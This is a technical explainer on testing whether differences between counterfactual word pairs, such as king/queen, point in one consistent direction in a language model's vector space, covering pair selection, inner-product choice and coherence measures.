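# Testing whether counterfactual pair differences share a single consistent direction

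## What it means for a concept to be one direction

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The network represents words and passages as vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands of numbers long. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that human concepts such as male/female or singular/plural correspond to directions among these vectors, so that going from a male word to its female counterpart always means moving in the same direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that a substantial share assume the hypothesis to justify a method. But whether it holds for a particular concept is an empirical question, which anyone with the model's weights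 and a list of matched words can test.

### Three kinds of vector

A model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each input token it stores a token embedding, the vector that enters the network before any layer has processed it. The layers then combine the vectors of all the tokens so far, and what comes out at the end is the context vector, the model's final internal vector for the text up to that point. To turn this into a prediction the model needs a second stored list: an unembedding vector for each token it might produce next. (Some papers call the context vector "the embedding", which causes endless confusion with the token embedding.)

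The prediction itself is simple arithmetic. The model multiplies the context vector with a token's unembedding vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. This sum, the dot product, is the token's score. A function called the softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. With λ(x) for the context vector of text x, and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y:

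P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Tied models use one table of vectors for both input and output, while untied models learn a separate table for each. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's two vectors in untied models are largely orthogonal (at right angles). A finding about the vector for "king" in an untied model's input table therefore does not carry over to the output table and has to be tested there separately.

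### Offsets

In a toy two-dimensional space, the first coordinate represents royalty and the second represents gender. Man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3), king at (4, 1) and queen at (4, 3). Woman minus man is (0, 2), and so is queen minus king. Each difference is an offset, which is one word's vector minus its partner's, always in the same order. The two words form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they should differ only in the concept being tested.

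The usual measure of whether two offsets point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the toy space the cosine is 1. If queen moves to (5, 3), its offset from king becomes (1, 2), whose cosine with (0, 2) is 0.89.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) first reported this pattern in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They found that each relationship between words had its own characteristic offset in the input-layer weights of a neural language model. In their now-famous example, king minus man plus woman gives a vector very close to queen.

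That arithmetic is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard analogy test searches for the word nearest to king − man + woman, excluding the three input words. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the test's score into its parts and found that the largest part comes from the closeness of the two words in a pair, such as king and queen. The test can therefore succeed even when the offsets point in rather different directions, so finding out whether they are parallel requires examining the offsets directly.

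### The definition and its log-odds theorem

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the old observation into a definition. A concept, for them, is any factor of variation that one can change in isolation, and they give it two values in a fixed order, such as male⇒female. A vector g is an *unembedding representation* of the concept if, with probability one over the concept's counterfactual pairs,

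γ(second word) − γ(first word) = α g, for some number α > 0.

The number α can vary from pair to pair, so the offsets can differ in length, but its sign must stay the same. If the offset from king to queen ran exactly opposite to the offset from man to woman, the two would lie on the same line but violate the definition. The offsets must therefore all lie on one ray, a half-line starting at zero. This is a weaker requirement than "queen equals king plus a fixed gender vector", which would also require the offsets to have equal lengths.

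A short derivation then connects the geometry to the model's predictions:

```
log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ]
   =  λ(x)·γ(queen) − λ(x)·γ(king)
   =  λ(x)·[γ(queen) − γ(king)]
   =  α λ(x)·g
```

The first step works because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels. The last step applies the definition. The full theorem, from Park and colleagues, is that if g is the unembedding representation of a concept, then for any context vector λ, the log-odds of the second word against the first, given that the next token is one of the two, equal α λ·g. Here α is positive and depends only on the word pair.

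So a single number, λ·g, determines which word in every pair is more likely. In the toy space, if g = (0, 1) and the context vector λ is (0.5, 1), then λ·g = 1. Both pairs have α = 2, so the log-odds are 2 for each, and the model favours queen over king and woman over man by the same factor of about 7.4. A pair with a longer offset, say α = 3, would have odds of about 20 to 1 in the same context, but it would favour the same side as the other two pairs in every context.

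The first two steps hold for any two words. "Banana" and "Tuesday" also have an offset, and its product with the context vector gives their log-odds exactly. The concept enters only at the last step, which requires the same g for all the pairs, and this requirement is the entire empirical content of "male/female is one direction."

The theorem covers only part of what people mean when they call a concept one direction. Park and colleagues distinguish three senses of linear representation: the offsets lie along a common line, a linear formula can measure the concept from the model's internal vectors, or adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. The theorem connects the first sense to the second, but connecting it to the third requires further assumptions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that a displacement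 and a linear readout are different mathematical objects, even when both are stored as arrays of the same size, because they transform differently when the coordinates change. The derivation above uses the offset between two unembedding vectors only as a readout of the context vector and never changes the context vector itself.

The softmax formula applies only to the last layer, and Lee and colleagues object to citing the theorem to support claims about middle layers. They want every such claim to specify its model, layer, concept and dataset, since the result can change with any of the four.

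### Why real offsets miss the ray

Two offsets are exactly parallel only if all their coordinates are in the same ratio. Vectors in LLaMA-2, the model Park and colleagues used in their experiments, have 4,096 coordinates. No two offsets between real word pairs will meet this condition exactly, and Park and colleagues concede that the common direction will "only hold approximately". Fournier and colleagues point out that offsets could be perfectly parallel only if a single dimension held the whole difference between France and Paris, and also the whole difference between China and Beijing. This fails partly because paired words differ in their other meanings too. For example, "queen" can also mean a chess piece or a kind of bee, and "man" can mean a human being of either sex.

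In word2vec, a widely used set of word vectors from 2013, Fournier and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.295 between offsets of the same grammatical inflection, such as singular to plural. That is an angle of roughly 73 degrees. The mean was 0.031 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms, and 0.000 for randomly drawn word pairs. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so 0.295 is well above chance. It is still far below the cosine of 1 that the offsets would have if they all pointed in the same direction.

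What does the shortfall cost? Write each offset as α g + r, where r is whatever the common direction leaves over. The log-odds for that pair then become

α λ·g + λ·r,

and the second term belongs to the pair alone. Go back to the toy queen at (5, 3), with offset (1, 2) from king, so that r = (1, 0). In the context (0.5, 1) the leftover adds 0.5 to the log-odds and does no harm. In the context (−4, 1) it subtracts 4. The common direction still predicts log-odds of 2 for both pairs, and woman does beat man by that margin, but the log-odds of queen against king come to −2. King wins, although the cosine between the two offsets is 0.89.

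The damage therefore depends on how far context vectors extend along r, which the angle between offsets does not measure. The angle is also partly a matter of convention, because an invertible linear change of coordinates keeps exactly parallel offsets parallel but can turn a cosine of 0.89 into almost any other value. Yao and colleagues make the general point that a constant offset can be defined without an inner product (the rule that fixes lengths and angles), but the cosines that researchers offer as evidence for it require one. Park and colleagues propose using the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal.

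### Five descriptions of the same offsets

When pair differences cannot be exactly parallel, "roughly parallel" can describe several quite different situations. A test has to distinguish between them, and a few small examples show that the mean cosine alone cannot.

| Description | Toy offsets | Mean cosine between offsets |
|---|---|---|
| No common component | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
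| One common component plus unrelated noise | (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (2, 0, 1), (2, 0, −1) | 0.73 |
| Mere class shift | (10, 1), (10, 1), (10, −2) | 0.97 |
| Several shared directions | (3, 2), (3, 2), (3, −2), (3, −2) | 0.59 |
| Exact ray | (1, 0), (3, 0), (0.5, 0) | 1 |

When the offsets have no common component, the pairs are unrelated. The three offsets in the table still have an average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and each has a cosine of 0.58 with it because each is included in the average. Computing a "concept direction" from a handful of pairs will therefore produce one, and the pairs will appear aligned with it even if they are unrelated.

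When most people say that a concept is a direction, they mean that the offsets share one common component plus noise. Here, every offset moves 2 units along the first axis and 1 unit in another direction that varies without pattern across pairs. Averaging over many pairs cancels the noise and leaves the first axis. Each individual pair still has its own r, which affects its log-odds as already described.

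A mere class shift is harder to spot. Fournier and colleagues point out that country names may occupy one region of the space and capital cities another, so all the offsets start in a similar place and end in a similar place. For example, suppose France is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1) and Canada at (0, 2), with Paris at (10, 1), Beijing at (10, 2) and Ottawa at (10, 0). The true offsets, shown in the table, have a mean cosine of 0.97. But if France is wrongly matched with Ottawa, China with Paris and Canada with Beijing, all three offsets become (10, 0), so the wrong pairs are more parallel than the right ones. The space separates countries from capitals but does not encode which capital belongs to which country. The average offset can't be used to detect this, because it is the mean of the capitals minus the mean of the countries, which is (10, 0) under both matchings.

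Park and colleagues' definition does not rule this out, because it refers only to the true pairs, and a clean displacement between two groups can satisfy it. The class shift is the right direction for someone who wants to know whether the model is about to name a city or a country, but it is a false positive for someone who claims that the model encodes the relation capital-of as a direction.

Several shared directions arise when a concept is really two or more. Suppose the first two offsets are both (3, 2) and come from royal titles, while two others are both (3, −2) and come from occupations. The offsets agree perfectly within each group, but the overall average is (3, 0), which matches no pair in the set. Offsets can also follow a regular pattern and have no average direction. If the four seasons lie on a circle at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the offsets from each season to the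 next point in four different directions and sum to zero. Lee and colleagues list the days of the week and the months of the year among the published counterexamples to one-direction claims, because some language models arrange them in circles. Such a concept isn't one direction, but Yao and colleagues still consider it compatible with linearity, because a linear feature can occupy a plane as well as a line.

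Temperature seems to be a case of this sort. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 18 water words, from ice to steam, and for Celsius and Fahrenheit values at a middle layer of Google's gemma-2-2b-it. They then took differences from colder to warmer. The mean cosine between differences was between 0.16 and 0.24 within each domain, and about 0.07 between a difference in water words and its Celsius counterpart. They conclude that neither domain has a single dominant "warmer" direction, probably because the points lie on a curve. The model has still organised temperature, since the pattern of similarities among the differences agreed across the domains, with a rank correlation of 0.62 against about 0.31 for shuffled labels.

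Those cosines of 0.16 to 0.24 are not very far below the 0.295 for inflection in word2vec, which Fournier and colleagues count, together with a further test, as a real regularity. The vectors come from different sources, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, similar values are used to support "no single direction" in one paper and "a linguistic regularity" in another, which suggests that the raw cosine does little to settle whether a concept has a single direction.

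The exact ray is the limiting case, in which the offsets differ only in length. It belongs in the list because the theorem assumes it.

### What depends on the answer

Reading a model along a concept direction means computing λ·g and drawing a conclusion from the value, for instance that the model expects a female word next. If the pair differences lie exactly on one ray, the conclusion holds for every pair. If they consist of one shared component plus noise, it holds on the whole but fails for some pairs in some contexts. If they reflect a class shift, a high value indicates "some capital city" but not whether that city matches the country.

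Whether the offsets share one direction matters more when editing. Adding a vector u to the context vector changes each pair's log-odds by the dot product of u and that pair's offset. If the offsets lie on a ray, the log-odds of every pair move the same way. If they fall into two groups, as in the table, the shift u = (1, 2) raises the log-odds of the pairs with offset (3, 2) by 7 and lowers those of the pairs with offset (3, −2) by 1. Checking the edit only on royal titles would not reveal this difference.

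Something similar happens in steering, where researchers add vectors to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. The study used differences between whole answers at a middle layer, where the log-odds theorem does not apply, but steering still worked better for behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions.

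## Choosing the word pairs, the space and the inner product

Before measuring angles, a researcher has to choose the word pairs, which of the model's vectors to subtract, and the inner product that defines the angles. Any of these choices can make the offsets look parallel when they share no direction, or hide a direction they do share.

### Where the pairs come from

One common source of word pairs is BATS (the Bigger Analogy Test Set), compiled in 2016 to test word analogies. Park and colleagues used it for 18 of their 27 concepts, had ChatGPT-4 write the pairs for eight more, and took the country–capital pairs from a separate list.

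A pair that works in an analogy is not always a counterfactual pair. For example, Park and colleagues list "ant" and "black" under thing⇒color, but changing one factor of "ant" and keeping the rest fixed does not produce "black". The pair "bus" and "seats", listed under thing⇒part, has the same problem. Thing⇒part was the only one of the 27 concepts whose offsets showed no common direction. This is weak evidence against a shared direction for counterfactual pairs, because the thing⇒part list contains hardly any.

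Even better pairs have stray differences. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that going from king to queen also means going from a k-word to a q-word, and from one playing card to its neighbour. Averaging removes stray differences that vary from pair to pair, but one that most pairs share becomes part of the concept direction. For example, the French⇒German list includes ami and Freund. German capitalises every noun, so noun pairs like this one also go from lowercase to uppercase. Park and colleagues found that their capitalisation direction overlapped with every language direction except French⇒Spanish, and they suggest that differing capitalisation rules are the reason. For male/female pairs in English, the stray differences to watch for are word frequency, length and the ending "-ess".

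The order within each pair also has to follow the meaning. If ten offsets are perfectly parallel and three of the pairs are then reversed, 24 of the 45 cosines between offsets are 1 and 21 are −1. The mean is only 0.07, even though all ten offsets still lie along the same line. Flipping pairs after seeing which vectors disagree is also a mistake, because it creates agreement by selection. Some relations have no natural order. Neither of two synonyms comes first, for example, which may partly explain why Fournier and colleagues measured a mean cosine of only 0.031 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms.

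### What the single-token requirement costs

Each unembedding vector belongs to a token, and many words are not single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no vector for "princess" and the pair prince/princess must be dropped. After this filter, Park and colleagues had 11 pairs left for male⇒female. The remaining pairs are biased toward common words, because vocabularies mostly reserve whole tokens for common strings, so any result describes common words rather than words in general. Because each model has its own vocabulary, a fair comparison between two models should use only pairs whose words are single tokens in both.

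A word that passes the filter may still share its token with other words. The French words "bas" and "est" are single tokens in LLaMA-2, but the same tokens also appear in "basalt", "basin" and "estuary". Each token has one vector for all its uses. Park and colleagues say they cannot correct for this and that it adds a lot of noise.

The requirement excludes nearly all the entries in the Open Multilingual WordNet, a large multilingual dictionary. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) found that on most models fewer than 1% of them are single tokens. They instead treat a word as a frame, an ordered sequence of linearly independent vectors (none of them is a weighted sum of the others), with one vector for each token. The order matters because different words can contain the same tokens. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad"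 (half) into the same two tokens reversed, so averaging the vectors would give both words the same representation. More than 99% of the dictionary's words have linearly independent token vectors. To compare two words, Valois and colleagues match their tokens by position, add up the inner products of the matched vectors, and divide by the square root of the product of the two token counts.

This makes multi-token words measurable, but it does not test whether offsets are parallel. In this framework, a concept such as woman-minus-man is the average frame of the "woman" words minus the average frame of the "man" words. The method does not require matched pairs of words, so it cannot distinguish an offset shared by every pair from a shift between the two groups' averages. Words project positively onto their own concept's frame, while random frames project to about zero, but this evidence is weakened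 because each word helped to build the frame it projects onto.

Another way around the limit is to use a linear map instead of subtraction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) introduces such a map from a specific thing's vector at an earlier layer, such as Babe Ruth's, to its category's vector at a later one, such as baseball player's. A linear map can move each input by a different amount and in a different direction, so its success would not show that the pairs share a common offset.

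Nguyen and Leng subtract the activations that two contrasting prompts produce. This works for any text, so it suits concepts such as truthfulness that no pair of tokens can express. But it moves the test out of the unembedding space, so the log-odds theorem no longer applies to the offsets. For male/female, it is cleaner to run the main test on the 11 or so single-token pairs and treat the prompt pairs as a second test with its own result.

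### Why no word may appear twice

Take three unrelated words a, b and c, whose vectors have the same length L and stand at right angles to each other. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions come close to this. Now form two offsets that both start from a:

```
(b − a)·(c − a) = b·c − b·a − a·c + a·a = L²
length of each offset = √2 L
cosine = L² / (2L²) = 0.5
```

Pairs that share a word can have correlated offsets even when the words are unrelated. If the vectors a, b and c are orthogonal and equally long, the offsets b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5, well above the 0.295 that Fournier and colleagues measured for real inflections. Two offsets that end in the same word also have a cosine of 0.5. If one pair ends where the other starts, as with b − a and c − b, the cosine is −0.5. A longer shared vector strengthens the effect. If a is twice as long as b and c, the cosine between b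 − a and c − a rises to 0.8.

Repeated words inflate the mean cosine between offsets most when a list maps many items to few values. Suppose a thing⇒color list matches 21 things with three colours, seven things to each. Of the 210 cosines, 63 are between offsets that share a colour. With random word vectors, those 63 would be about 0.5 and the rest about 0, for a mean of about 0.15. If the measured mean were 0.3, which might look respectable, the list alone would account for half of it.

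The remedy is to use each word in only one pair, counting "king", "King" and "kings" as the same word because their vectors are similar enough to cause a milder version of the problem. If a relation requires repeated words, one can leave out the cosines between pairs that share a word.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between concepts. Park and colleagues tested six concepts that connect the same four forms of a verb, with pairs such as add/adding, adding/adds and adding/added. They observed that directions for verb concepts overlap and attribute this to similar meaning. But if the lists contain the same verbs, even random vectors would give a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 between any two of these concepts that share a form, so some of the overlap may be an artefact.

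### Which vectors to subtract

The right space depends on the claim being tested. A test of how the model's output separates "king" from "queen" should use unembedding vectors, whereas a test of how the model stores its input should use token embeddings.

Testing claims about changing the model's internal state requires context vectors, and therefore pairs of texts, such as Park and colleagues' example of "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Replacing one text with the other should change the odds of the target concept without affecting any independent concept. Park and colleagues concede that such pairs are hard to find.

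In a tied model the first two choices coincide. Adding the same constant vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change the softmax output, so the origin is arbitrary in an untied model, but in a tied model the constant also changes the input to the first layer. Cosines between whole word vectors depend on the origin, while offsets don't in either kind of model because subtraction removes the constant.

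### Near-parallel offsets depend on the coordinates

Training does not determine the angles between vectors. Replace every unembedding vector γ with Aγ + β, where A is an invertible matrix and β a constant vector, and replace every context vector λ with A⁻ᵀλ (the transposed inverse of A, applied to λ). Each score becomes

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ + β) = λ·γ + (A⁻ᵀλ)·β.

The last term is the same for every word in the vocabulary, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change. As Park and colleagues note, the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for every version of them.

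Exactly parallel offsets survive this, since 2g and 3g become 2Ag and 3Ag. To see what happens to nearly parallel ones, take the offsets (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) and stretch or shrink the second coordinate:

| Change to the second coordinate | Offsets | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) | 0.6 |
| Multiply by 2 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |
| Multiply by 0.2 | (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 0.98 |

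Halving the second coordinate of every context vector compensates for the doubling. For example, the context (2, 1) gives the original offsets log-odds of 2.5 and 1.5, and the context (2, 0.5) gives the doubled offsets the same log-odds. Three models with identical behaviour could therefore lead to the conclusions "unrelated", "moderately aligned" and "one direction".

The choice of inner product can change the result even more in higher dimensions. Eleven offsets in 4,096 dimensions will almost certainly be linearly independent, in which case one invertible linear map makes them all nearly identical and another makes them mutually orthogonal. Someone who chooses the inner product after seeing the offsets can therefore get any answer they like, so the inner product has to come from something other than the pairs under test.

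Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible map after a hidden layer in two small image classifiers and undid it in the next layer, which left their predictions unchanged. The cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average in the first network, which classifies handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in the second. In both, the overlap between each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after was only about 0.72 (1 would mean the same neighbours). Cain recommends using quantities that no such map can change, or else choosing the coordinates and stating the choice.

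### The inverse-covariance inner product

Park and colleagues choose coordinates based on what the concepts mean. Under their causal inner product, two concepts are at right angles if they are causally separable, which means that each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not causally separable, since a word cannot switch to both languages at once.

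Finding this inner product directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. The shortcut rests on an assumption about the vocabulary: for a token drawn uniformly at random, knowing the value of one concept says nothing about the value of a separable one. Learning that a random word is French gives no hint as to whether it refers to a man or a woman. (The draw is from the vocabulary and not from ordinary text, where French passages might happen to be mostly about men.)

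Let the inner product of u and v be uᵀMv, for a matrix M. Suppose there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, and let the columns of a matrix G be their directions, each scaled to length 1 under M. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

```
directions orthogonal, length 1:     GᵀMG = I        so  M⁻¹ = GGᵀ
readouts uncorrelated over tokens:   GᵀMCMG = D⁻¹    with D diagonal
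substitute M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹:              C = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ
choose D = I:                        C = GGᵀ         so  M = C⁻¹
```

The second line uses the fact that, under this inner product, a concept's readout of a vector γ is its direction times Mγ. Anyone can compute the resulting inner product, uᵀC⁻¹v, from the model's weights. Multiplying every vector by C^(−1/2) and then taking ordinary cosines gives the same cosines as this inner product. This multiplication is called whitening, and it gives the vocabulary variance 1 in every direction and removes correlations.

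The only justification for choosing D = I in the last line is convenience. Orthogonality leaves one free number per dimension, or 4,096 in LLaMA-2, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. Setting them all to 1 amounts to assuming that the vocabulary varies equally along every concept direction.

This matters more for coherence than for the original purpose. If the two coordinate axes in the table above are the directions of two separable concepts, stretching the second axis keeps them at right angles. All three versions therefore satisfy the causal requirement, even though the cosine between the two offsets is 0.6 in the first, 0 in the second and 0.98 in the third. Orthogonality between concepts therefore does not fix the angle between two offsets of the same concept.

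There is a better reason to prefer the inverse covariance, and it does not depend on causal separability at all. If a map A changes the unembedding vectors, their covariance becomes ACAᵀ, and

(Au)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀC⁻¹v.

Whitening cancels the A. Suppose the vocabulary in the example has variance 1 along the first axis, variance 4 along the second and no correlation between them. Whitening halves the second coordinate, and the cosine is 0.88. If the second coordinate had already been doubled, its variance would be 16, so whitening would divide the coordinate by 4 and the cosine would still be 0.88. The whitened cosine remains a convention, but it is the same for every equivalent version of the model, while the ordinary cosine can differ between them.

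Multiplying the unembedding vectors by C^(−1/2) changes the scores unless the context vectors are multiplied by C^(1/2). This rule is easy to get wrong. Nguyen and Leng follow it when they whiten activations.

Unembedding offsets and activation differences also tend to lean towards different directions in the space. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reused the 27 concepts on 17 models and sorted directions by the vocabulary's variance along them. In the four models where the paper compared unembedding offsets with random token pairs, the concept offsets leaned towards high-variance directions and the random ones slightly away from them. Activation differences leaned towards low-variance directions in all 17 models, and more so than random directions in 13. The inverse-covariance theory predicts something like this. According to Park and colleagues, multiplying a concept's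 unembedding direction by C⁻¹ gives its direction among context vectors, and C⁻¹ shrinks components along high-variance directions.

### Euclidean against causal on real models

Park and colleagues compared the two inner products by plotting the overlap between all their concept directions. On LLaMA-2, the ordinary Euclidean product did surprisingly well, with most separable concepts close to orthogonal. Its clearest failure was frequent⇒infrequent, which overlapped with many concepts it should be independent of. The causal product reduced these overlaps considerably. It also showed a connection between English⇒French and the two other language pairs that include French, which the Euclidean product had mostly missed. On Gemma-2B, a Google model with tied weights, the causal overlaps still made semantic sense but the Euclidean ones did not. Park and colleagues suggest that the tied weights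 may be the reason.

Nguyen and Leng offer an explanation for why whitening makes little difference in LLaMA-2. They found that the token matrices of its 7B and 13B chat versions have a similar spread in all directions, so whitening has little to correct. The concept directions they computed from activations were nearly the same with and without it. A LLaMA-2 result that holds both with and without whitening is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same result from Gemma.

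Some support for whitening comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild vectors from a small number of features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that training them on unwhitened unembedding vectors gave features with no coherent meaning. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya and colleagues found less support. They tried to carry concepts from one language to another by rotating one set of vectors onto the other, and tested whether whitening first would help. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time. Whitening with fake covariance matrices, which had the same variances but along random directions, beat plain rotation 51.0% of the time.

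That null result may be weak evidence here. Acharya and colleagues whitened with the inverse square root of the covariance, but if the vectors they transformed were activation differences, as their main set-up suggests, they should have used the square root according to the theory. Their control is still worth copying. If a fake covariance raises the coherence of male/female offsets as much as the real one does, the gain comes from evening out the variances and doesn't depend on the particular directions.

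Park and colleagues compared the angles between concepts under both inner products, but they used only the causal one to measure how well each offset aligns with its own concept. Their results therefore don't show which inner product makes the offsets of one concept more parallel.

### The objection from high dimensions

A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extended the framework to categories such as animal and mammal, and reported orthogonality between levels of a hierarchy. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They found the same pattern for nonsense categories filled with random objects and for untrained unembedding vectors. They also found that words for joy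 were roughly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

If a vocabulary has no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal, and any categories one invents from separate sets of tokens will be orthogonal too. Real vocabularies are larger than that, so the result holds only approximately. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two of them in n dimensions has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

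The objection makes the Gemma comparison much weaker evidence, because whitening would have removed those overlaps whatever the concepts were. It also applies to later work. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats causal products near zero as a sign that concepts are approximately separable. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an "atomic" inner product and cites as support that angles between entities centre close to 90 degrees. Both results need a comparison with random directions before the near-zero products can count as evidence about the concepts or entities.

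The objection does not explain why overlap appears where meaning predicts it. The capitalisation direction overlaps with the language pairs that differ in capitalisation but not with French⇒Spanish, a pattern that random vectors would not produce. The overlap among verb concepts doesn't count as a second example because their word pairs share words, which could explain the overlap.

High dimensionality makes coherence within a concept easier to check, because coherent differences should have cosines well above zero, while unrelated vectors have cosines near zero. In 2,048 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is more than 13 standard deviations above the mean for two random vectors, so high dimensionality alone does not explain it. Shared words and class shifts can produce such a cosine, and whitening doesn't remove either effect. Whitening may even sharpen the shared-word artefact, since it pushes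 word vectors towards equal lengths and right angles, which would make the cosine between two differences that share a word exactly 0.5.

Whitening can also hide a real direction, which is the greater danger. If the vocabulary were no larger than the number of dimensions, whitening would make the offsets king-to-queen and man-to-woman exactly orthogonal, however parallel they were before. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens for 4,096 dimensions, about 8 per dimension, and Gemma-2B has about 125, so the same whitened cosine may not mean the same thing in the two models. For the same reason, computing the covariance from the test words alone is always a mistake. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) avoids it by whitening Gemma's full vocabulary before picking out the words of interest.

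### Reporting both geometries

Newer work has not settled on a replacement. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that two context vectors should count as close if they lead to similar output probabilities. For small differences, this replaces the single covariance matrix with the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, so the matrix changes with every context. That suits steering, but it doesn't provide a fixed inner product for comparing a list of offsets. For instance, when the model expects only "father" or "uncle", the matrix contains almost no variation in the direction from "father" to "mother".

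Researchers should therefore report coherence under both the Euclidean and the inverse-covariance product, and decide to use both before looking at the pairs. The report should also state whether the covariance is centred, which tokens were used to compute it, and whether a small constant was added to its diagonal to keep the inverse from magnifying directions with almost no variance. If the pair differences are coherent only under the Euclidean product, a few high-variance directions, such as word frequency, may be responsible. The same kind of direction may instead have obscured the concept in the Euclidean results if the differences are coherent only under the inverse-covariance product.

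Another check avoids the choice of inner product and follows Cain's advice to use quantities that don't depend on coordinates. The product of a pair's offset with a context vector is the pair's log-odds, which is the same in every equivalent version of the model. One can therefore run the model on a few thousand ordinary passages, record the log-odds of queen against king and of woman against man in each, and compute the correlation between the two series.

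## Measuring how parallel the offsets are

After choosing the pairs, the space and the inner product, a researcher needs to measure how parallel the offsets are. Researchers use several measures, which can give very different results on the same data. The example below uses four invented offsets, one of which is three times as long as the others.

| Pair | Offset | Length | Unit offset |
|---|---|---|---|
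| father, mother | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| son, daughter | (3, −4, 0) | 5 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) |
| uncle, aunt | (3, 0, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| hero, heroine | (9, 0, −12) | 15 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) |

A unit offset is an offset divided by its length, which leaves only its direction. All four have a cosine of 0.6 with the first axis, an angle of about 53 degrees. They differ in the direction of the component perpendicular to that axis.

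### Four measures

The most direct measure is the mean cosine over all pairs of offsets, which Fournier and colleagues call the offset concentration score. With u₁ to u_N for the unit offsets, it is

score = Σ uᵢ·uⱼ / (N(N − 1)), where the sum runs over all i ≠ j.

In the example, four of the six cosines are 0.36 and two are −0.28, so the score is 0.147. The maximum score is 1. The minimum is −1/(N − 1), because a large set of vectors cannot all point away from each other. The four seasons on a circle reach this minimum, with a score of −1/3. One unusual pair can lower the score. If nine offsets are parallel and a tenth is at right angles to them, nine of the 45 cosines are 0 and the score is 0.8.

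The mean cosine to the concept direction compares each offset with the average instead of with every other offset. The four unit offsets average to (0.6, 0, 0), so the concept direction is the first axis and the mean cosine is 0.6, four times the concentration score for the same offsets.

The mean of the unit offsets also has length 0.6. Averaging cancels the components on which the offsets disagree, so this length is 1 when all the offsets point in the same direction and 0 when they cancel completely.

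The variance of the offsets is their average squared distance from their mean, which equals their mean squared length minus the squared length of their mean. The raw offsets in the table have a mean squared length of 75, and their mean, (4.5, 0, −2), has a squared length of 24.25, so the variance is 50.75. The variance is hard to interpret by itself because doubling every vector in the model would quadruple it. Dividing it by the mean squared length gives 0.68, which does not depend on the scale.

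| Measure | Unit offsets | Raw offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Offset concentration score | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Mean cosine to the concept direction | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Length of the averaged offset | 0.60 | 4.92 |
| Variance around the mean | 0.64 | 50.75 |
| Variance as a share of mean squared length | 0.64 | 0.68 |

For unit offsets, these measures all contain the same information. The variance is 1 minus the squared length of the average. Dividing the sum of squared distances by N − 1 instead of N, the usual correction for small samples, makes the variance exactly 1 minus the concentration score (0.853 in the example). High concentration, low variance and a long average for the same unit offsets should therefore be counted as a single finding.

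### When to normalise

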